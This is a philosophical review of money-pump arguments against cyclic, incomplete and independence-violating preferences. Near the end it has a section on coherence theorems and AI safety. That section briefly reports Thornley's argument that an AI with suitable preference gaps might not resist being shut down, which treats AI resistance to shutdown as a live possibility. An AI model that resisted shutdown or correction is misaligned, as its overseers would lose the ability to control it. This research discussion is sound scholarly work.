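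One commenter on the post repeats a rule designed for people whose preferences have gaps, which is never to choose an option that you like less than one you have turned down. In the upfront pump, the rule forbids B at offer 2, because the academic has turned down A-minus and prefers it to B. It forbids C at offer 3, because she has turned down B and prefers it to C. So she keeps A without paying. The rule's appeal is that people with gaps can always follow it without acting against a preference, but the academic must refuse C at offer 3 even though she prefers it to A.

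Gustafsson, replying elsewhere to a similar proposal about preferential gaps, wrote that he never supposed that agents have bad memories. His point is that an option someone could have had earlier gives them no reason to reject anything now. What we paid for a cinema ticket is no reason to sit through a bad film, even if we remember the price exactly. But we also remember our promises, and those do give us reasons. A plan that nobody else relies on looks more like the ticket, though a person may be able to bind herself in something like the way she binds herself to others.

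Arif Ahmed proposes a milder policy called self-regulation, under which an agent avoids, if she can, any step that may lead to an outcome she wouldn't have picked from everything on offer. The academic has no favourite contract, but she can rule out A-minus because she prefers A both to A-minus and to the only contract she likes less than A-minus. So she refuses the first offer and pays nothing. Gustafsson objects that this conflicts with the proof by contradiction, since she refuses A-minus and ends up with something she likes less.

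He also designs a pump that works on people who regulate themselves. Suppose the academic holds a ticket that gives her an equal chance of contracts A, B and C. After the draw, the dean will offer to replace A with C, B with A, or C with B, for $40. If she still prefers each replacement after paying $40, she will accept whichever offer he makes. Her chance of ending up with each contract will be the same as before, but she will be $40 poorer. Before the draw, the dean proposes not to make the offer if she pays him $20. She would rather keep the ticket and pay nothing, but she expects to lose either $20 or $40, and Ahmed's policy doesn't cover cases where she can't reach a better outcome. So she pays $20 to avoid an offer that she would want to accept.

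### Accepting whatever comes later

Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, does without backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. Mr Whippee, who sells ice cream, announces three deals, and she can accept or refuse each of them:

1. Give up a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry.
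2. Give up a pint of strawberry for a pint of chocolate.
3. Give up a pint of chocolate for a pint of vanilla.

Whether she should accept the first deal might seem to depend on whether she will accept the other two. The table shows how much vanilla, strawberry and chocolate she ends up with, in that order, for each possibility.

| Later deals | If she accepts deal 1 | If she refuses deal 1 |
|---|---|---|
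| Accepts both | 1, 1, 1, less money | 2, 0, 1 |
| Accepts deal 2 only | 0, 1, 2, less money | 1, 0, 2 |
| Accepts deal 3 only | 1, 2, 0, less money | 2, 1, 0 |
| Refuses both | 0, 2, 1, less money | 1, 1, 1 |

In every row, accepting deal 1 gives her one more pint of strawberry, one less pint of vanilla, and a little less money. She prefers that exchange, so she should accept the deal whatever she does later. The same reasoning applies to deals 2 and 3. After all three, she has one pint of each flavour, as before, and less money. She can foresee this loss and still prefer to accept each deal.

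This argument makes no assumption about whether Jones will be rational later, but it does assume that her preference between two flavours stays the same however much ice cream she has. Dougherty admits that it therefore doesn't apply to someone whose cycle disappears once she has at least two pints. It also doesn't apply to cycles among options that one can't combine, such as the academic's contracts, since she can hold only one post.

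The argument also assumes that Jones's choices don't influence one another. If accepting the first deal would make her accept the rest, and refusing it would make her refuse the rest, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right. She gets the same ice cream either way but pays money in the top left, so she should refuse. Someone who follows McClennen's advice is in a similar position, because her decision about the plan settles all three deals. Dougherty can exclude such people by assuming that Jones makes each choice based only on her preferences, but a defender of resolute choice won't accept that a rational person must choose that way.

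### One choice among all three

In 2013 Gustafsson argued that foresight and resolve are irrelevant. The department head could offer Mr. S. all three contracts at once and make him choose one. Whichever he chooses, he prefers another. Because he makes only one choice, he has no later trades to foresee and no plan to stick to. Davidson and colleagues had given the same argument before they told the story of the bribes.

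In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper replies that cyclic choice takes time. If Mr. S. makes only one choice, Piper argues, the contract he chooses is the one he most prefers, because his choice is our only evidence of what he prefers. To find a cycle, we would need several choices between pairs, made one after another. Piper concludes that Schick's and McClennen's proposals remain relevant, and adds that an agent who can't remember the past and plan accordingly isn't capable of rational choice.

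As Piper says, this assumes the theory of revealed preference. Piper adds that Davidson and colleagues certainly did not reject that theory, but they found it generally more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that a person has over a period of time, with choices as evidence for them. One reason was that if preferences simply were choices, each choice might come from a momentary ranking with nothing wrong with it, and nobody could ever establish how a person ranked more than two options. A sugar lump is soluble and flammable at the same moment, even though nobody can dissolve it and burn it at once. Similarly, although Piper is right that it takes time to display a cycle, Mr. S. can have all three preferences at the same time when he walks into the office.

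Levy (2014) makes a better objection in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. Mr. S.'s preferences concern pairs of contracts, so he need not prefer C to A when B is also available. If he doesn't, he can take A from the three without regret. Levy also points out that he could pick one at random. The first suggestion might work for someone whose view of two options changes when a third appears, but not for the academic as we have described her. She prefers C to A because $1,000 outweighs the difference in title, and it still does when B is available.

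Someone with cyclic preferences can pick an option at random, but that gives her no reason for choosing it over the others. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, describes a student, Sophie, who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. Choosing a major is a single decision, so nobody can pump her for money. But she wants to justify her choice to herself, and no subject passes even the modest test that she prefers none of the others to it. She could compare only two subjects and take the one she prefers, but she would be ignoring something she considers relevant. Sandmann calls this indecision, and thinks the term applies whether or not we also call her irrational.

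The single choice therefore depends again on the rule that one shouldn't take an option when a preferred one is available. Nobody with a cycle among all the options can obey it. Gustafsson infers that the preferences are at fault, but the academic could blame the rule and say it was only meant for people who have a favourite. She could adopt a weaker rule, like the one that excluded A-minus and left A, B and C. The upfront pump has an advantage here because she chooses between only two outcomes at a time, and she can't as easily dismiss the rule that she should take the one she prefers.

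### What kind of fault is it?

The proof about the upfront pump contains two contradictions. Each is between the premises about how a rational person chooses and a supposition that the agent could reach some offer without being irrational. Neither contradiction is between her preferences. Without the premises about rational choice, the proof describes someone who holds A, prefers it to A-minus, and accepts A-minus anyway, which is possible.

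The academic also doesn't have two opinions of the same thing. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, held that anyone vulnerable to a Dutch book has contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction. This is true of Nora, who put two prices on one bet. But the academic never judges A-minus better than A. She accepts A-minus because she prefers it to B, which she expects to get otherwise. She could write down all her preferences before the first offer and not change any of them.

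If a person with cyclic preferences is at fault, the fault is practical and lies in how she would have to act on those preferences. Whether it is a fault depends on two norms. Separability requires her to consider only what she can still get, while unexploitability requires her to compare what she ends up with to what she could have kept at the start. Johanna Thoma objects to some money-pump arguments because such norms rest on different ideas of what a person's ends are. Her ends could be the best of what is open to her now or the best of what was open to her at first, and neither idea supports both norms. Thoma is criticizing an argument with a stronger premise than unexploitability, but the objection applies here too.

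Gustafsson thinks we can accept both norms, since they never conflict for people whose preferences fit expected utility theory. On his view, the money pump is meant to reveal preferences that force someone to violate one of them. But the lack of conflict shows only that a person can satisfy both norms, and she may not have to. An academic who looks only ahead can pay the $20 and say that it was the best she could do at the time. One who looks back to the start can refuse every offer and keep contract A. Each can keep her cyclic preferences by rejecting one of the norms. If she accepts both, as many people would on reflection, she can no longer think her preferences are in order.

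## Does avoiding exploitation require all of expected utility theory?

Even if the upfront money pump works and nobody can rationally have cyclic preferences, this does not establish the rest of expected utility theory. The coffee drinker violates transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. The person who cannot choose between the pyramids and the panda has incomplete preferences, and people who make Allais's choices violate independence. None of them need pay in the upfront pump, which works only on cyclic strict preferences. Gustafsson therefore needs other arguments against them, and some of these require us to accept a good deal more.

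### Intransitivity without a cycle

Ines, a second academic, chooses among the same three contracts. Like the first, she prefers A to B and B to C. But she thinks the extra $1,000 exactly makes up for the lesser title, so she is indifferent between A and C, which violates transitivity. If the dean offers her A-minus, then B, then C, she need not accept C at the last offer, so the reasoning that led the first academic to pay doesn't hold for her.

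Gustafsson turns Ines's preferences into a cycle with a small fee. Let A-minus be A with the fee deducted. Because Ines prefers A to B, she still prefers A-minus to B if the fee is small enough. Because she is indifferent between A and C, the same fee should make her prefer C to A-minus. She now prefers A-minus to B, B to C, and C to A-minus, so the dean can pump her after all. A small bonus on C would have the same effect. The coffee drinker's case needs two fees because there are two indifferences to break.

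The weak step is the assumption that a small fee always breaks a tie. This assumption is a special case of transitivity, so someone who doubts transitivity can doubt it too. A traveller might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar, while preferring the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that indifference that persists despite a fee behaves like a preferential gap, for which he has a separate money-pump argument. The strength of this argument for transitivity against the traveller therefore depends on the strength of his argument about gaps.

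In 2010 Gustafsson proposed a different method, which uses gambles. Suppose a wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and the colour determines which cup the coffee drinker gets.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Plain | Middle | Sweet |
| Gamble 2 | Middle | Sweet | Plain |
| Gamble 3 | Sweet | Plain | Middle |

The drinker prefers the plain cup to the sweet one and is indifferent between every other pair. On red, gamble 1 gives a better cup than gamble 3, and on the other colours the two gambles tie. Under a principle of dominance, the drinker should therefore prefer gamble 1 to gamble 3. Likewise, the drinker should prefer gamble 3 to gamble 2 (because of blue) and gamble 2 to gamble 1 (because of green). These three preferences form a strict cycle.

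The traveller's attitude to Austin and Boston is not a counterexample to dominance, so this method does not beg the question as the method using the fee does. But if the three colours are equally likely, each gamble offers the same chance of each cup, so expected utility theory requires indifference between the gambles. Dominance never conflicts with that requirement for people whose preferences fit the theory. The coffee drinker could reasonably say that dominance is a good principle only for those people.

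Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, raised two other difficulties. One is that dominance depends only on the colours the drinker thinks possible, and a theorist cannot dictate which those are. Someone convinced that the wheel never stops on red has no reason to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 3, and is left with an ordinary ranking of gamble 3 first, then gamble 2, then gamble 1.

The other difficulty is that preferences among the prizes may depend on how the uncertainty turns out. Mongin imagines a climber who may go up Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) or Gran Paradiso (4,061 m) next year. All three will be equally dull if the climber is in excellent shape by then, and equally horrendous if the climber is in poor shape. Only in fair shape will the climber have the coffee drinker's pattern, preferring the highest peak to the lowest but having no preference between peaks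 adjacent in height. Gambles that depend on the climber's fitness therefore involve only one strict preference, and no arrangement of them produces a cycle.

The obvious remedy is to let a wheel decide the prize instead. Mongin answers that "red" would then cover all three states of fitness, so the climber would have no definite preference given red. This seems too strict, because if the climber already prefers Mont Blanc without knowing next year's fitness, learning that the wheel stopped on red should not change that. Mongin concludes only that the argument's scope is restricted, not that it is invalid.

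Both of Gustafsson's methods also apply to longer chains, provided at least one link is a strict preference and the others are strict preferences or indifferences. If they succeed, they establish what he calls strong acyclicity, or Suzumura consistency, without assuming completeness. Transitivity requires more, since the committee that ranked X above Y and Y above Z, but left X and Z unranked, was Suzumura consistent but not transitive. To show that a person with such preferences is irrational, we need an argument against gaps in preferences.

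### A pump for preferential gaps

Suppose the person who cannot compare the pyramids with the panda is about to save the pyramids (A). Someone offers to let her save the panda (B) instead. If she accepts, he offers to replace the panda with the pyramids minus one cracked block (A-minus). She has no preference between A and B, and none between B and A-minus, so neither trade goes against her preferences. If she makes both, she ends up with damaged pyramids when she could have had intact ones.

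But her preferences don't require her to accept either trade. If she refuses the first, she saves the intact pyramids. If she accepts the first and refuses the second, she saves the panda, which she doesn't consider worse. The upfront pump forces the academic either to pay or to act against a preference at some point, whereas this pump only makes a loss possible. It is also a poor way to make money, because she may take the panda and refuse the second trade.

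Gustafsson agrees that this pump is not enough, but he uses it to derive a rule:

1. Making both trades is irrational, because she gives up something she could have kept for free.
2. If her preferences are rational, at least one of the two trades must be irrational by itself.
3. The second trade is not irrational. By separability, only the options still open to her matter, and she has no preference between those.
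4. So the first trade is irrational. It is irrational even if she never makes the second, because whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what she will in fact do later.

She should therefore keep A rather than move on to a choice between B and A-minus. This rule of precaution protects her from the two trades above, but it makes her exploitable in a longer series. In that series, she starts with A, and the offers stop as soon as she accepts one. Let A-double-minus be the pyramids with two cracked blocks, and B-minus the panda species with a few animals lost.

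| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B-minus | She keeps A | Either |
| 3 | B | She may end up with A or B-minus | Accept |
| 2 | A-double-minus | She will end up with B | Either |
| 1 | A-minus | She may end up with A-double-minus or B | Accept |

At offer 3, refusing might leave her with B-minus, which is worse than B, and can't get her anything she prefers to B, so Precaution requires her to accept. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with two cracked blocks instead of one, and can't get her anything she prefers to one cracked block. So she accepts A-minus, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

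Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that she can avoid both pumps by following the policy discussed earlier of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has turned down. She then never ends up with anything worse than A. In the first pump, she has already turned down A when she reaches the second trade, so she keeps B. In the longer one, if she turns down one cracked block, she also turns down two cracked blocks. She then either accepts the panda or refuses it, and if she refuses it, she must also refuse B-minus and keeps A.

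The policy never makes her act against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. She would turn down X to reach a choice between Y and Z only if at least one of them was no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires her to take Z, which goes against a strict preference only if she prefers Y to Z. But then she would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, so by transitivity she would prefer X to both and would not have turned it down. This proof fails for the academic, whose strict preferences are not transitive, which is why the same policy makes her refuse a contract she prefers.

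The policy violates separability because it makes the choice between B and A-minus depend on a past chance to keep A, which Gustafsson regards as a sunk cost. This objection is weaker here than it was against the academic's resolve to refuse every offer, because someone with a gap in their preferences has to settle the choice somehow, and the policy only does that.

### Independence and continuity

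In Gustafsson's pump for independence, the victim also pays a fee in advance. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. This is a simpler version of Allais's pattern. She has a 2/3 chance of winning a ticket that gives an even chance of $3 million, so overall she has a 1/3 chance of $3 million. A dealer announces that if she wins the ticket, he will offer her $1 million for it. She knows she would accept, which would turn her gamble into a 2/3 chance of $1 million, and she likes that less. So she pays him a small fee not to make the offer. She could have kept the original gamble for free by planning to refuse the offer and then doing so.

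This argument does not assume completeness, but it shows only that adding the same chance of a third prospect to both options must not reverse a preference. The independence axiom also rules out the preference being replaced by indifference or by a preferential gap (neither preference nor indifference). Gustafsson relies on completeness and transitivity to exclude those cases.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a post of March 2026, argues that people can violate independence without being exploitable. It starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows from separability, which the post calls consequentialism, together with the requirement to carry out one's plans. A resolute person rejects separability, plans to refuse the dealer's million, and refuses it. The post also claims, mistakenly, that people who foresee their own later choices are immune because they never depart from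 their plans. Gustafsson's dealer collects his fee from exactly those people. Resolve does prevent exploitation, but the resolute person has to turn down $1 million that she prefers to the ticket, unless she assesses the whole gamble and not just what is left of it. So the dispute about independence is much like the one about the academic, and unlike the one about gaps.

Continuity is harder to defend. Someone violates it if she prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. Suppose she is due to get two bars, with a one-in-a-trillion risk of death instead. She would pay a fixed fee to remove that risk, even if it were a million times smaller, so the exploiter can collect the same sum for removing almost no risk.

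But she still gets a tiny chance of a benefit for her money, so she has not paid for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". It needs a new principle against paying a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit, and he concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle against paying for nothing. Someone who would pay to remove any risk of death, however small, has little reason to accept the new principle.

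### The claim about AI systems

Writers on AI safety have also used arguments like these to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the standard money pump to someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better.

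He says this example belongs to a large family of "coherence theorems", and that anyone whose choices can't be seen as maximizing expected utility is using a dominated strategy. If so, an AI that doesn't visibly waste what it wants would look to us like an expected utility maximizer.

In another of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange because she bought oranges for 4 apples each and sold them for less. She could have avoided the loss by trading at rates that fit some fixed relative value of apples and oranges. But she could also have avoided it by not trading at all, as we might expect if she had no view about how apples compare with oranges.

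For Allais's pattern, Yudkowsky describes someone who pays a penny before a coin toss to swap one gamble for another, and another penny afterwards to swap back. Anyone who foresaw the second payment would not make the first, which is why Gustafsson's dealer charges in advance. In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls these examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. For the real argument, he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

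### The complete class theorem

To see what Wald's theorem does, suppose a walker assigns these utilities to three policies:

| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 8 | 5 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Wear a raincoat | 3 | 7 |

Neither the umbrella nor taking nothing beats the raincoat in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, with an average utility of 4 in rain and 7.5 in dry weather. The raincoat is therefore dominated. It also fails to maximize expected utility whatever the probability of rain, because taking nothing is better if that probability is below 1/2 and the umbrella is better if it is above 2/7.

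By the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a positive chance. We don't have to assume that the walker has degrees of belief, because they follow from the requirement not to waste utility.

We do have to assume the utilities in the table. Thornley points out that the theorem starts from complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent without them will do anything wasteful. A walker with a preferential gap between getting wet and carrying an umbrella could not fill in the table. (Averaging over the coin toss also assumes that the utilities are of the kind that can be averaged.)

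According to Thornley, the other results that people cite support Yudkowsky's claim even less. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's similar theorem establish which preferences a utility function can represent, and neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. Money-pump arguments come closest, but they rest on disputable premises such as separability. They can support a prediction about AI only if separability is true of how advanced systems actually choose, and it is false of any system that follows Thornley's policy.

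Some readers objected to the title. One said that by the same reasoning there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley answered that the target was the claim that every agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will use a dominated strategy in at least some situation, not the word "theorem". Thornley seems right that none of the cited theorems implies this claim, and the objection doesn't show otherwise.

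### A toy coherence theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent that moves from state to state in a fixed number of steps. Each action determines the next state with certainty, and only the final state has value. They prove that some policies can't be optimal unless every final state has the same value.

Their example is an agent that could move anywhere at each step but always stays where it is. A robot that starts in the kitchen of a house, for instance, stays there although it could have moved to the hall. If its policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as valuable as the hall. The robot also stays in the hall when it starts there, so the hall must be at least as valuable as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, so all the rooms must be equally valuable.

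The theorem involves no trader or money pump, so the objection that nobody will ever try to pump us does not apply. The complaint that any behaviour maximizes some utility function also fails here. It is true if each step along the way can have value, but Wentworth and Lorell give value only to the final state. They acknowledge that their setting contains no uncertainty, so the theorem does not yield expected utility. A commenter on the post objected that an agent we can represent as a utility maximizer need not work like one internally.

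The theorem has a more basic limit as a reply to Thornley. A robot with a preferential gap between every two rooms might also stay wherever it starts, and it would lose nothing by its own standards. Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence concerns revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices. But when the robot sometimes ends in the kitchen and sometimes in the hall, they infer that the two are equally valuable, which rules out a gap. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that revealed preference theory assumes completeness.

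### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Perhaps preference gaps are harmless at first but don't last. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats coherence arguments as describing a pressure on agents. Wentworth and Lorell argued in 2023 that agents face such a pressure to fill gaps. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any trade. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But they disagree about how anchovy compares with each of the others, so the pair has gaps there.

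Suppose that half the time John and David hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agreed in advance to drop both vetoes, they would eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. They would get pepperoni in place of mushroom, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom. When the two trades are not equally likely, they can still make this kind of gain by dropping each veto with a suitable probability.

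Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the loss, not the gaps. An agent that foresees both trades can make them without first acquiring a preference for anchovy over mushroom, since neither trade goes against its preferences. An agent that doesn't foresee them won't notice the loss, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth objected that real agents can think ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that such an agent can still compare how likely each choice is to lead to each outcome, and avoid any plan it likes less than another.

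That answer also works for the pizza example, if the pair choose a plan before they know which pizza they will hold and then keep to it. To an observer, they might then seem to have filled the gap. Wentworth suggested that Thornley's policy amounts to filling gaps one choice at a time. Thornley agreed that past choices constrain later ones, but said that an agent might take a very long time to face enough choices to complete its preferences, and might never do so.

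Thornley's interest in the question is practical. An agent with a preferential gap between two outcomes need not give anything up to make either more likely, so an AI with the right gaps might not resist being shut down. Thornley concedes that this AI might not resist having its gaps filled either, and calls that a serious limitation.

### Does expected utility rule out dominated choices?

The claims so far concern whether avoiding dominated choices requires maximizing expected utility. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post based on joint work with Jingni Yang, disputes the converse claim that maximizing expected utility rules out dominated choices. Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. It gives every set of states a probability, and its axioms require infinitely many states. If we can number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on,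 each single state has probability zero, although together they have probability one.

One act might give 1/n more utility than another in each state n. The first thousand states have a total probability of zero, and in every later state the better act gives less than 1/1,000 more utility, so its advantage in expected utility is less than 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for the first million states, or any finite number, so the advantage must be zero. An agent that obeys all of Savage's axioms is therefore indifferent between the two acts, even though one is better in every state.

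The usual repair assigns probabilities to only some sets of states and requires probabilities to add up over infinitely many states too. According to the post, this works but gives up the generality of Savage's theorem. The post doesn't settle whether an AI system ever faces infinitely many relevant states, so the result is a reason for caution about the axioms more than about AI systems.

### Gaps in preference data

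Developers may remove preference gaps even without pressure from exploitation. People who supply preference data for training AI systems usually have to say which of two answers is better, and can't say they are unable to compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this can make a fully rational person look less than fully rational, and that we should abandon the assumption of completeness. In the example of the pyramids and the panda, a person might pick B over A and A-minus over B, and would certainly pick A over A-minus. The data would then show a cycle, although her only strict preference was for intact pyramids over cracked ones.

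## Can a preference cycle be reasonable, or does it vanish on a fuller description?

The academic has a reason for each of her three preferences, unlike the person who had to choose between the pyramids and the panda. Philosophers have described many similar cases in which the cycle looks sensible. A defender of transitivity can reject one of the preferences or describe the options more fully and show that there was never a cycle.

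### Three apartments

Edward retells an example in which Johanna Thoma is looking for an apartment and cares about size, view and commute. She can afford three:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | A skyline, a lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | A brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A because the extra space and better view outweigh the longer commute. She prefers C to B because the even larger space and shorter commute outweigh the view of a brick wall. She prefers A to C because the shorter commute and better view outweigh the smaller size. In each comparison, the option she prefers is better in two of the three respects, so the cycle has the same form as those that majority voting can produce.

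A defender of transitivity will say that she has misjudged at least one of these trade-offs. Suppose she moves from A to B, then to C, then back to A. She gains 60 square metres, then loses them. Her commute gets 55 minutes longer, then 30 minutes shorter, then 25 minutes shorter. The view gets better, then much worse, then goes back to the garden. If small differences add up to large ones, these gains and losses cancel, so the three moves can't all be improvements overall, even though she thinks each one is.

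It would not be surprising if someone with cyclic preferences had made a mistake. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, points out that we seldom start with a preference between two complicated options. We start with attitudes to their features, such as space or a short commute, and have to work out a preference from those. We can get this wrong by our own standards. Someone might even prefer an option that is worse in one respect she cares about and better in none.

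### Differences that do not add up

The argument about moving house assumes that differences add up. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) denies that they always do. Fred is about to buy a slice of pizza for $2 when he remembers that he could have spaghetti for $4. He likes spaghetti much better, and an extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he changes his mind. For the same reason, he then decides on saltimbocca for $6. But an extra $4 does matter to him, and he doesn't like saltimbocca enough to pay that much more for it than for pizza, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

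Baumann assigns numbers to the differences between the lunches and none to the lunches themselves:

| Change of plan | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| From spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| From saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every change can be an improvement because differences in taste add up while differences in money do not. Two taste differences of 0.3 make 0.6, but paying $2 more twice is a loss of 0.002 to Fred, while getting the $4 back is a gain of 0.799. The academic's cycle works in much the same way, since a $500 raise counts for less than a better title and a $1,000 raise counts for more.

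Baumann still thinks that some people's preferences must be transitive to be rational. One example is Kurt, who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. We would find Kurt baffling, and Baumann calls him irrational. Fred's cycle can be explained, because he weighs two things and one of them isn't additive. Baumann concludes that we should presume Fred rational until someone gives a specific reason to think otherwise.

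One might suggest that Fred work out how much he wants each lunch, price included, and compare the results. These would be numbers, so they could not form a cycle. Baumann replies that there is no such thing as how much Fred wants a lunch apart from how he ranks it against other things.

Even if that is right, Fred's attitude to money is hard to defend. Suppose he has $6 in his pocket. After lunch he will have $4, $2 or nothing, and what he can do then depends on how much is left, not on which lunches he compared. If he needs $4 for the bus home, switching from pizza to spaghetti leaves him without the fare. If he needs $2, switching from spaghetti to saltimbocca does. Either way, one of the $2 differences matters a good deal, and he was wrong to dismiss both. This looks like the specific reason Baumann asks for. It is less clear that the academic has made a similar mistake, because the pleasure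 of a raise may really depend on what she compares it with.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a harder case in 1990. In Edward's version, a patient is attached to a device with settings from 0 (no electric current) to 1,000 (agony). He can't feel any difference between two neighbouring settings. Each day he can move up one setting and receive £10,000. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, because each step brings money and no noticeable increase in pain. But he prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with £10 million. The cycle resembles Temkin's spectrum of pains, but Temkin's argument is about which pain is better, and its steps are large enough to notice.

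To keep transitivity, we have to reject at least one of the thousand preferences between neighbouring settings. If the agony at setting 1,000 is worse for him than £10 million is good, and both the harms and the benefits add up evenly, then the average step does him more harm than £10,000 does him good, so some of the steps leave him worse off overall.

The patient will answer that a step he can't feel does him no harm. Gustafsson replies to a similar point about cups of coffee like those discussed earlier. The drinker can indirectly tell the plain cup from the middle one, because the plain cup tastes different from the sweet one and the middle cup doesn't. Likewise, the patient may be unable to tell two settings apart directly but able to tell only one of them from a third. The two settings can therefore differ in how they feel, though this doesn't settle where he should stop.

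Chrisoula Andreou thinks that the patient's preferences may be perfectly rational but that he also needs another standard. In *Choosing Well* (2023), she distinguishes preferences, which compare one option with another, from judgments that put an option in a category such as "great", "good" or "poor". The patient can see that some of the low settings, with the money he would have by then, are good and that the highest ones are terrible. Because the boundaries between categories are vague, no single step takes him from a clearly good setting to a clearly worse one, so the categories give him no reason to refuse any particular step. But they can guide him if he considers the whole series. On Andreou's view, rationality requires him not to end up in a worse category than he could have reached, so he must stop at some point even though he prefers the next setting to the one he is on.

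Thoma agrees that he should stop but doubts that he needs the categories. The rule that excluded A-minus for the academic may be enough. It excludes an option if the chooser prefers some other option both to it and to everything he likes less than it. He prefers setting 50, where he has £500,000 and only a little pain, to setting 1,000. The only settings he likes less than 1,000 are nearly as painful, and he prefers 50 to all of those too. So the rule excludes 1,000. It relies entirely on his preferences between pairs, but he has to apply it to the whole series.

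Both proposals leave the cycle in place and sometimes require the patient to act against a preference. Gustafsson's separability principle forbids acting against a preference in this way, because at each step the patient can only get what is still ahead of him. This is the same disagreement as the one about whether the academic may stick to a plan to refuse the dean's offers.

Baumann's own view also has trouble with this case. He accepts that anything good is better than anything neutral and that anything neutral is better than anything bad, so he allows cycles only among options that are all good or all bad. Setting 1 with £10,000 is good, and setting 1,000 is bad. If every setting is good, neutral or bad, then some single step up goes from a good setting to one that isn't good, and the patient should prefer the lower of those two settings. All thousand preferences can be reasonable only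 if the boundary is vague, as Andreou thinks it is.

### Choices that call for a comparison

Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, collected cases in which people choose in cycles deliberately and with good reason. An employer, for instance, cares much more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. She hires the candidate with the higher score unless the scores are within three points of each other, in which case she hires the more experienced one. Consider three candidates:

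- Ana: IQ 115, seven years' experience
- Ben: IQ 117, three years' experience
- Cleo: IQ 120, no experience

Suppose an employer compares candidates by a simple rule that leads her to hire Ana over Ben, Ben over Cleo, and Cleo over Ana. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare such rules to rounding in arithmetic. The rules save effort and may be worth using even if they sometimes produce a cycle. But this defends the employer's method more than her preferences. If she had time to weigh the candidates carefully, she could rank them, so a defender of transitivity can say that the rule only approximates what she really prefers.

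Their most convincing case is about betting, and it comes from the statistician Colin Blyth. Here is a version with three runners who race in pairs:

| Runner | Time over the course |
|---|---|
| A | Always 13 minutes |
| B | 14 minutes with probability 0.6, 11 minutes with probability 0.4 |
| C | 12 minutes with probability 0.6, 15 minutes with probability 0.4 |

A beats B whenever B takes 14 minutes, which has a probability of 0.6. C beats A whenever C takes 12 minutes, which has the same probability. B beats C if C takes 15 minutes, or if C takes 12 and B takes 11, which has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Someone who wins a fixed prize for picking the winner should therefore bet on A against B, on B against C, and on C against A.

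The usual money pump doesn't work on this bettor. Suppose she has bet on A in a race against B, and someone offers to switch her bet to C for a small fee, since C usually beats A. She will refuse because C isn't running. She might pay to bet on a different race if it gave her a better chance, but she would stop once she had bet on B against C, the best bet available, with a 0.64 chance of winning.

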